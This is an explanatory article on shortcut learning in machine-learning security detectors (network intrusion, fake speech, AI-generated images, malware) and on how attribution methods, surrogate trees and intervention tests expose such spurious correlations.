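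The shortcut came from how the dataset stored its recordings. Ordinary traffic always included an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of machines on the local network, but about 90% of the VPN traffic did not. As a result, the same byte position could hold different kinds of information. For instance, VPN recordings without the header had a number identifying the communication protocol where ordinary recordings had part of a hardware address. A decision tree that used only three bytes reproduced all of the classifier's decisions on the test data.

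Jacobs and colleagues then altered the test data to see whether the classifier really depended on those bytes.

| Part of the input altered | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the decision tree | 0.955 |
| A block of 32 bytes that included those three | 0.856 |
| The first 64 bytes | 0.734 |
| The first 128 bytes | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, because the classifier could use other accidental differences in the headers. An investigator who had stopped there might have concluded that the classifier was sound. The last alteration could have destroyed some useful information along with the shortcuts, but it left more than four-fifths of the input unchanged, and the classifier then did about as well as random guessing.

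Another dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, contains synthetic recordings of benign traffic and 13 kinds of attack. Several groups have reported precision and detection rates above 99% on it. One of the attacks is Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The dataset contains very few examples of Heartbleed, as few as three in the test portion, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a detector can recognize the attack.

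In all the recorded Heartbleed attacks, the connection stayed open between requests, which produced unusually long total waiting times. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server leaked its data. A classifier that had detected every Heartbleed example in the original test detected none of the new ones. The new traffic still contained a relevant clue, since reply size is a core feature of this attack and the server's largest replies were about as big as before.

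CIC-IDS-2017 also contains a shortcut based on where traffic comes from. Every internet packet has a time-to-live value, a counter that each router on its path reduces by one. The creators of the dataset launched the attacks from outside the network and recorded benign traffic from machines inside it. The attacking machines' operating systems also used different starting values, 64 for most attacks and 128 for one type. The counter therefore indicated where a packet came from and which kind of machine sent it.

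A classifier called nPrintML, which treats each bit in the packet headers as a separate feature, had an F1 score of 0.999 on this dataset. Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live bits and retrained it, then repeated this with other prominent features until only the bits for one group of optional settings remained. The score was still 0.990. The classifier used 4,480 features and the recordings came from a single artificial setup, so the data contained too many accidental differences to remove one at a time.

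They also tested the original nPrintML model on about 4,000 connections from a university campus. Its average F1 score was 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 attempts to overload a server. It recognised some port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers, but apparently by the absence of a second packet. Most scans in its training data consisted of a single packet, so this was enough to identify them, but most of the campus scans had a second packet. The labels for the campus traffic came from another detection system and may contain errors, but such errors are unlikely to explain why the model missed every overload attack.

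Two research groups examined Kitsune, a network intrusion detector that learns from normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it. Its developers had tested it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%. Jacobs and colleagues reported that the attack phase had about six times as many packets per second as the normal phase. When they spread the attack's packets out, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the normal range.

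Kitsune never trains on attack labels, so it could not have learned a shortcut from them. The spurious correlation was in the test recording, where high volume made the attack too easy to detect. Volume is still somewhat relevant, since some attacks do flood a network. Both groups claim only that this test provides little evidence of how well Kitsune would detect a less conspicuous attack, not that it fails on other attacks.

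The group behind Trustee has since widened its search to nine models from eight networking papers whose results it could reproduce. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report the findings in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, an editorial note from January 2025. They call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand how it makes its decisions, and they judged none of the nine credible. In each case, they traced the fault to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used. The note has not been peer reviewed, the survey was informal, and several of the models are the ones described above, so it is not an independent replication.

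### Fake speech

Security researchers also train detectors to recognise artificial speech, which criminals can use to impersonate someone. ASVspoof 2019 is a standard dataset for this task. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) found that the dataset's genuine recordings had much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fake ones. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim these silences from their training data, so the systems produce speech without them.

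Studies in this field report the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate when it is set to wrongly accept fake recordings as often as it wrongly rejects genuine ones. Random guessing gives 50%. A small network given only the length of the opening silence achieved 15.1%. Silence also affected a detector given the full recordings. Its equal error rate rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when Müller and colleagues trimmed the silences from the test recordings.

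Retraining on trimmed recordings did not solve the problem. Three types of network had error rates of 5.9% to 8.3% on the original recordings, but 26.3% to 27.3% when trained and tested on trimmed ones. In authorship attribution, by contrast, retraining restored most of the lost accuracy.

The results on a second set of recordings suggest why. One of the three networks had an error rate of only 0.68% on trimmed recordings from the same six speech-generation methods as its training data, but 26.27% on the main test set, where most of the methods were new. The network had learned to recognise fakes from the methods it was trained on, and silence had made this ability appear to extend to other methods.

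The silent parts of a real recording still contain faint background noise and traces of the microphone, and Müller and colleagues consider it legitimate for a detector to look for these. They object to detectors using the length of the silence, which reflects how people prepared the recordings.

More recent detectors often build on large speech models already trained on other data. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) repeated the silence test with one of these models, WavLM Base. They left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. A detector can therefore still use the shortcut even if its speech model never trained on ASVspoof.

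Removing silence had more mixed results on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. Elabid and Arar found that training on trimmed speech reduced errors on the unaltered recordings for three of the layers. For three others, it helped only when they trimmed the test recordings too. They also describe a separate analysis of two other speech models, in which silence accounted for 13% to 14% of the difference between genuine and fake speech on ASVspoof but at most 0.5% on In-the-Wild. This suggests that silence is a useful cue mainly in ASVspoof, the older dataset, and that a detector relying on it would have little evidence to use on other recordings.

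### AI-generated images

Image detectors have a similar problem with file compression. Photographs are usually JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space and leave slight traces in the picture. Researchers often save generated images as PNG files, which discard nothing. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found this difference in six common datasets. In one of them, the photographs had been converted to PNG but still carried traces of the earlier JPEG compression.

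Detectors trained on GenImage, a large dataset that combines ordinary photographs with the output of eight image generators, were more likely to classify generated images as real after the images were compressed. Compression could have erased traces left by the generator, so a second test used uncompressed photographs, which have no such traces. It showed that compression itself made one detector more likely to classify images as real. The detector correctly classified 80.45% of the photographs before compression, 94.84% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression.

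Image size was another cue, because each generator produced images of a fixed size while the photographs varied. Detectors were less accurate on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data. Grommelt and colleagues removed both the compression and the size differences. This made the test more valid and raised the accuracy of two types of detector by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators they had not trained on.

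The same fault still affected research in 2026. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a collection in which all the real images used one set of JPEG compression settings and all the generated images used another, so a program could separate them by reading only the file header. The detectors in that study did much worse on a second collection, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether this was due to the different subject matter or the loss of the compression cue.

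*Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports that most detectors did substantially worse on four test sets when the generated images were lightly compressed to match the format of the real ones. The paper's own detector, trained on video as well as images, remained stable. *BIAS-ID* (2026) measures how compression shifts detectors' scores. AIDE's scores shifted towards "real" as compression increased, while B-Free, whose developers had taken steps against dataset bias, gave stable predictions at low and moderate levels. Detectors can therefore avoid using compression as a shortcut, although many still do.

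Even a detector that requires no training can get a misleading score on such data. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes one that seemed to work better on compressed images, an implausible result that came partly from the difference in file formats in GenImage. When the researchers saved all the images in the same way, the improvement fell by half. Almost all of the rest came from a single generator, whose images were small, had been enlarged, and were affected unusually by compression.

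### How common is the problem?

These cases come from researchers who were looking for faults, so they cannot show how often faults occur. Arp and colleagues made the best-known attempt at a count by checking 30 security papers for ten common mistakes. Sampling bias, meaning data that does not represent the real problem well, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping, their term for data leakage, in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

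The reviewers marked spurious correlations as present in 20% of the papers. This is probably an underestimate, because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt and could not reach a verdict when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions. They chose papers in which machine learning was prominent rather than a random sample, so the percentage may not apply to security research as a whole. Of the 135 authors they surveyed, 49 replied, and these agreed with 63% of the findings on average.

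Later work has done more to extend this count than to test it. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reuses the verdicts on the same 30 papers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) covers research on large language models in security and reports spurious correlations in 31% of papers, though most of those verdicts are only "likely present".

Checking more detectors directly would give a better estimate, but this is often impossible. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* cites an earlier review of nearly 750 papers on AI in security published between 2013 and 2022. The reviewers could run only 46% of the code and data packages the authors provided, and only 20% of the code repositories they tested reproduced the published results.

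## How do explanation methods reveal a shortcut?

An analyst can find a linear classifier's strongest cues by listing its largest weights. This doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of one byte or pixel depends on the rest of the input. Researchers instead score the parts of a single input, look for patterns in those scores across thousands of inputs, or train a simpler model to imitate the network.

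### Integrated gradients

An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. One possible score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, but it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the feature is 2, the gradient is zero and the feature gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if the feature were 0. The same problem can occur with a detector that is nearly certain of its answer, because small changes to the input then barely affect its output.

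Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline to the input. The baseline is an artificial input meant to contain no information, such as a black picture. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. In other words, it is the feature's distance from its baseline value multiplied by its average gradient along a straight line.

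For F = x₁·x₂, the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 3) consists of the points (2α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1. At each point, the gradient for each variable equals the value of the other variable.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from baseline | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient at fraction α | 3α | 2α |
| Average gradient | 1.5 | 1 |
| Attribution | 3 | 3 |

The attributions add up to 6, which is the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, meaning that the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input would give 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the model's output.

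A program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral. In the example, their formula gives a total of 6.30 with 20 steps and 6.02 with 300. They advise developers to compare the total with F(x) − F(x′) and use more steps if the two differ.

The attributions depend on the baseline. If it is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), only x₂ changes along the line, and the attributions become 0 and 6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong, because each is the answer to a different question. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline, integrated gradients would give a black border a score of zero even if the model relied on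 it.

The method can expose shortcuts that few people would think to look for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The words "how many" made the network more likely to predict a numeric answer, as they should, but the name "Charles" made it more likely to predict a yes-or-no answer.

However, the scores do not show how features work together. The features in 1.5x₁ + x₂ also score 3 and 3 at the input (2, 3), but each contributes independently. In x₁·x₂, neither has any effect without the other. An analyst who sees two high scores therefore cannot tell whether removing one feature would halve the output or reduce it to zero.

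### LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs only the model's outputs. To explain a prediction about a text, it makes many copies of the text with randomly chosen words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts these outputs from the words that remain. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, with a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. The linear model is limited to a few words, and its coefficients for those words are the explanation.

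Ribeiro and colleagues applied the explanation method LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-back posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Training without many of these words lowered accuracy on the newsgroup test to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%.

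LIME can find only shortcuts that its on-off features can express. For pictures, Ribeiro and colleagues switch patches of similar pixels on and off. They note that these patches could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The compression shortcut in detectors of AI-generated images would probably be equally hard to find with patches, because compression leaves traces throughout a picture.

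SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and recording how much each changes the output. The amount depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With M features, the score of feature i is

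φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S.

For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 6, so each input's Shapley value is 3, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods can differ, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

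The number of sets doubles with every additional feature and passes a million at 20. Kernel SHAP therefore tests only a sample of them and fits a linear model, much as LIME does, but with different weights. In the x₁·x₂ example there are four on-off combinations. If all four have equal weight, a linear fit with a constant term gives each feature a score of 3 and a constant of −1.5, which adds up to 4.5 at the input itself instead of 6. Kernel SHAP's weights force the fit to be exact when all the features are present and when none are. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once one has decided what a missing feature means, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

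- The scores add up to the output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- A feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

How an explanation method treats missing features is especially important for shortcuts. Suppose a model relies entirely on a shortcut, and the core feature has the same value as the shortcut in every training example. One version of the Shapley value estimates missing features from those that are present. The shortcut can then be worked out from the core feature, so each gets half the credit, although the model ignores the core feature. Another version fills in missing features independently of the others and correctly gives the shortcut all the credit, but it has to run the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree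 only when features are independent, which a shortcut and a core feature seldom are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the first version, but their practical approximations assume independence.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, begin with the output score and divide it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. They repeat this until they reach the input. The rule is

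Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance already given to neuron j and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. The result depends on how the network computes its answer, and Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but have different LRP scores.

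| Method | What it needs from the model | Source of the scores | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | gradients | average gradient between baseline and input | output minus baseline output |
| LIME | outputs only | linear fit to altered copies | not fixed |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs only | average effect of adding a feature | output minus the output with no features |
| LRP | contributions in every layer | output divided backwards, layer by layer | output |

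Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So if one method ranks a suspicious feature first, another may not.

### Searching a whole dataset

An attribution explains one prediction, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some examples of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. They examined a neural network and an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both had excellent test scores. For some horse pictures, LRP traced the neural network's decision to the horse and rider, but traced the Fisher vector classifier's decision to the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the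 horse pictures had such a tag.

To avoid checking thousands of such maps by eye, they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. SpRAy first uses LRP to make an attribution map for each picture in a class, then shrinks the maps to the same small size. Next it measures how similar the maps are and groups them by spectral clustering, which links similar maps in a network and looks for tightly connected groups. The calculation also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive eigenvalues, called an eigengap, suggests that the maps fall into clearly separate groups. An analyst then examines each group to work out what its maps have in common.

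SpRAy compares attribution maps rather than photographs, so it can group two pictures of different horses together if the classifier relied on the same corner of both. It produced four groups for the horse class. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones.

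SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two models. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. Aeroplane pictures mostly had plain blue sky there, and the network had learned to use the resulting border as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

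*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later made it easier for an analyst to see unusual groups in larger datasets. It takes the coordinates that spectral clustering calculates for each map and uses two standard techniques, t-SNE and UMAP, to plot them in two dimensions.

SpRAy probably works best for shortcuts that stay in roughly the same place, as the tag and the border did. If the shortcut is a string that can occur anywhere in a file, maps of its position may have little in common. Also, a shortcut present in every example of a class won't produce a separate group, so the analyst has to recognise it from the only group.

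Ribeiro and colleagues have a simpler approach for analysts who can only look at a few explanations. Their program gives more importance to features that appear in the explanations of many inputs. It selects inputs one at a time, choosing the one that adds the most important features not yet covered. This avoids showing the analyst ten explanations that all contain the same word, but it is likely to leave out a shortcut that affects few inputs.

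### Imitating the detector with a decision tree

A surrogate model describes the detector as a whole. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that leads to a label. A person can read a small tree from top to bottom and see which features it uses. Trustee, a tool that Jacobs and colleagues built for network security, creates such a tree.

1. It runs the detector on the training data and replaces the true labels with the detector's answers, because the tree has to reproduce the detector's mistakes too.
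2. It trains a tree on part of a random sample and tests it on the rest.
3. Wherever the tree and the detector disagree, it adds those cases, with the detector's answers, to the data for later trees. It repeats this and the previous step many times.
4. It selects the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the detector.
5. It prunes this tree to the k branches that classify the most inputs.
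6. It repeats the whole process to get several pruned trees, and keeps the one that agrees with the others most often on average.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30% of the data, 50 trees per round, ten rounds and ten branches. The last step makes the final tree less likely to depend on a lucky sample, but the tree can still differ between runs because the sampling is random.

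Pruning matters because faithful trees can be very large. For a detector trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the dataset with the Heartbleed attacks, the unpruned tree had 899 nodes. Jacobs and colleagues kept three branches, and the remaining tree first split on the size of the server's largest reply, which is a legitimate sign of Heartbleed. They found the unusual waiting times only after removing reply size from the data and looking for the next most important feature. If they had stopped at reply size, the detector would have looked better than it was.

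Trustee also produces a report on the tree. If very few features are enough to reproduce the detector, it may have learned a shortcut, or the task may simply be easy. A detector that remains equally accurate after developers remove its most important features and retrain it is also suspect. Jacobs and colleagues take this as a strong indication of spurious correlations, although a task with many good core features would give the same result. A network expert therefore has to interpret the report. Jacobs and colleagues also say that a single shortcut is enough to show that a detector cannot be trusted, but that failing to find one does not prove the detector trustworthy.

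High fidelity also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the features in the tree. The three-byte tree for the VPN classifier had perfect fidelity, yet the classifier did not need those bytes. Fidelity measures only whether two models give the same answers. If several accidental features occur together in the data, a tree that uses one and a classifier that uses another will agree on every input.

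### A case from malware detection

In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to measure how much two malware detectors rely on parts of a file that should not matter. The detectors, MalConv and BBDNN, are convolutional networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs, and both were trained on EMBER, a public malware dataset.

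Perasso and colleagues chose three regions of a Windows program file as likely sources of spurious correlations and compared them with the section that contains the program's code. The first region is the header at the start of the file, which remains only for compatibility with DOS, an older operating system. The second is the "slack", the unused bytes between sections. It exists because the compiler, the software that turns source code into a program, reserves more space than each section needs. The third is the overlay, extra data that some files have after their last section. Malware authors often rename or remove the standard code section, so the researchers treated the first section marked as executable as the code section.

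They tested 210 malicious and 210 benign programs. The malicious programs included 30 from each of seven families, such as ransomware and keyloggers, and the benign ones came from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation. The baseline was a file containing only a special padding symbol, which the detectors treat as a 257th byte value. This was a sensible choice because slack bytes are often zeros, and a baseline of zeros would have given those bytes no attribution.

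For each file, Perasso and colleagues calculated 50 gradients, squared the attributions, and divided each region's total by the total for the whole input. The averages were as follows.

| Detector | Files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | benign | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0 |
| MalConv | malicious | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 |
| BBDNN | benign | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0 |
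| BBDNN | malicious | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0 |

Code had the largest share of the attribution in every row, so these detectors do use the program itself. But in benign files, slack bytes accounted for about a quarter of the attribution for MalConv and two-fifths for BBDNN, far more than in malicious files. Perasso and colleagues suggest that the detectors may focus too much on unused space. They also scored each detector by subtracting the shares of the three suspect regions from the share of the code, which gave 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN. These scores average over both classes, and the same subtraction on the table's figures for BBDNN on benign files alone gives only 0.05.

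For malicious files, roughly 31% to 33% of the attribution lay outside all four regions. Perasso and colleagues think the detectors very likely learned other spurious correlations there.

The study is small and describes itself as preliminary. All the benign programs came from one source, so the share for slack bytes could differ in software from other companies. MalConv read only the first 1 MB of each file and BBDNN only the first 100 KB, and most of the files were longer than 1 MB. The overlay comes at the end of the file, so the zeros in the last column may mean only that the detectors never received those bytes.

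The shares are hard to interpret without knowing how large the regions are. A region with more bytes can collect more attribution, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge, so a share of 0.26 would be unremarkable if slack made up a quarter of the input. Squaring the attributions also makes a byte with twice the attribution count four times as much, and it removes the sign, so the table does not show whether the slack bytes made a file look benign or malicious.

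Attribution also does not prove that the slack bytes caused any decision. Integrated gradients describes the detector's behaviour along an artificial path from an empty file to the real one, and most points on that path are not possible files. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers seldom state and that seldom hold. Researchers can find out whether a detector depends on slack bytes only by changing those bytes.

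### From suspicion to proof

An attribution, a group of similar maps or a decision tree gives the analyst a hypothesis that the detector relies on a certain feature. The analyst then needs domain knowledge to judge whether that feature is part of the task. An intervention test, like Pfungst's with the horse Hans, can show whether the detector uses the feature.

Domain knowledge settles some cases. For example, a source tag has nothing to do with horses. Hurdles are less clear, since they belong to riding but are not part of a horse. Slack bytes are also less clear. Perasso and colleagues treat them as irrelevant but note that malware developers can exploit such gaps in a file. A detector that checks slack bytes for hidden content may be using a core feature, while one that uses the amount of empty space to recognise a particular compiler is using a shortcut. Attribution to the region as a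 whole cannot distinguish the two.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the horse tag by intervention. They first cut it out of horse pictures to see whether the Fisher vector classifier needed it. This greatly weakened the classifier's decision but had almost no effect on the neural network. The network served as a control, because its stable answers showed that the pictures were still recognisable. They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari to see whether the tag alone could change the answer, and the Fisher vector classifier switched from "car" to "horse".

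Different interventions answer different questions.

| Intervention | What a changed result would show |
|---|---|
| Remove the feature from an input | the model's answer depends on it for that input |
| Add the feature to an input from another class | it can override the other evidence |
| Change a group of related features together | the model relies on the group, even if it can do without any single member |
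| Remove the feature from the training data and retrain | the data does not contain an equally good substitute |
| Collect new examples in which the correlation does not hold | the shortcut causes errors on realistic inputs |

Even if the retrained model in the first test does as well as the original, the original may still have relied on the feature that the researchers removed. Retraining tests a new model, and a model may have other shortcuts to use, as the VPN classifier did.

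A positive result can also mislead if the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a model's score may then drop just because the input is strange. Jacobs and colleagues likewise advise keeping altered network traffic realistic enough to expect the detector to handle it. A useful precaution is to make a change of the same size to a part of the input that should not matter and compare the effects.

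For MalConv and BBDNN, such a test would replace the slack bytes in copies of the programs with slack bytes from programs of the other class, leaving the code unchanged. If the detectors' scores changed much more than after an equally large change elsewhere, the slack bytes would be the cause.

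## Can explanations find a shortcut nobody suspects?

An analyst can run an intervention test only on a feature they already suspect. Explanations sometimes point to such a feature, as when they led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padded borders of aeroplane pictures. But these successes don't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because the missed shortcuts remain unknown. To measure that, researchers plant a shortcut themselves and check whether the explanations reveal it.

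### Tags, stripes and blurs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three kinds of shortcut in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut went with a single class. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the patient's bone age group, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

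The researchers then checked that their models had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the linked class, added the signal, and measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. They call this share the spurious score. If 90 of 100 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They counted models scoring above 0.85 as spurious, and models scoring below 0.1 for every class and all three signals as normal.

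They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, and guided backpropagation discards negative values on its way back through the network. They compared the resulting maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. Three comparisons mattered most:

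- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of an image that has the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model for an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because the spurious model then looks normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a normal and a spurious model for an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model then looks spurious.

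The results for two of the methods on hand X-rays were as follows.

| Measure | Tag, integrated gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, integrated gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps located the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they did not locate the blur. Guided backpropagation was the best method for finding the tag but the worst on the other two measures.

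The maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain-gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for spurious ones, so they wrongly suggested that the normal models relied on the tag slightly more. One likely reason is that a tag is sharp and conspicuous. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that some methods of the same type as guided backpropagation produce maps that do not depend on the network's higher layers, and such maps may mostly show what stands out in the picture.

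### Why the analyst had to know the signal

An analyst using an attribution map to find the tag has to look at an image that contains it, ask for an explanation of the class linked to the tag, and recognise the highlighted letters as irrelevant. If the image has no tag, the only clue is that the map looks wrong.

Blur is even harder to find, because a map shows which parts of an image the model relies on but not which properties of those parts. Even a map that highlighted the whole background would not show whether the model was using the blur or the scenery.

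Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal, but the scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. By their own scale, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the maps of the spurious and normal models did differ. An analyst could use that difference only if they had a normal model for comparison and knew how much two normal models usually differ, and analysts rarely have both.

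The measure also assumes that the analyst has no images with the signal, but an auditor with an ordinary in-distribution test set would have many. That may be why Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the aeroplane borders.

Two other kinds of explanation also required the analyst to guess the signal. In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the analyst collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images using the network's internal activity. TCAV then measures how strongly a class's score responds to that concept. When the researchers tested for each spurious signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the attribution maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were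 statistically indistinguishable.

Influence functions estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. For a tagged image, they ranked many tagged training images near the top, but an analyst has to choose a tagged image to examine first. The top-ranked examples also belonged to the correct class more often in models that had learned a shortcut, which could give the analyst false confidence.

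### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. These were the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
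|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the spurious model. Without a warning, all three types of explanation still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a 3.

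Adebayo and colleagues studied how a mixed group of people handled images of dogs. A quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and none judged a file or a network connection. Malware analysts might do better because they know which parts of a file matter, or worse because they cannot take in thousands of bytes at a glance. The researchers say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond images.

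### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They argued that explanations can contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it, so they replaced the person with a classifier.

Their images showed simple synthetic shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise across the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify from a single explanation whether each of the remaining 60 models relied on the signal. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

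| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

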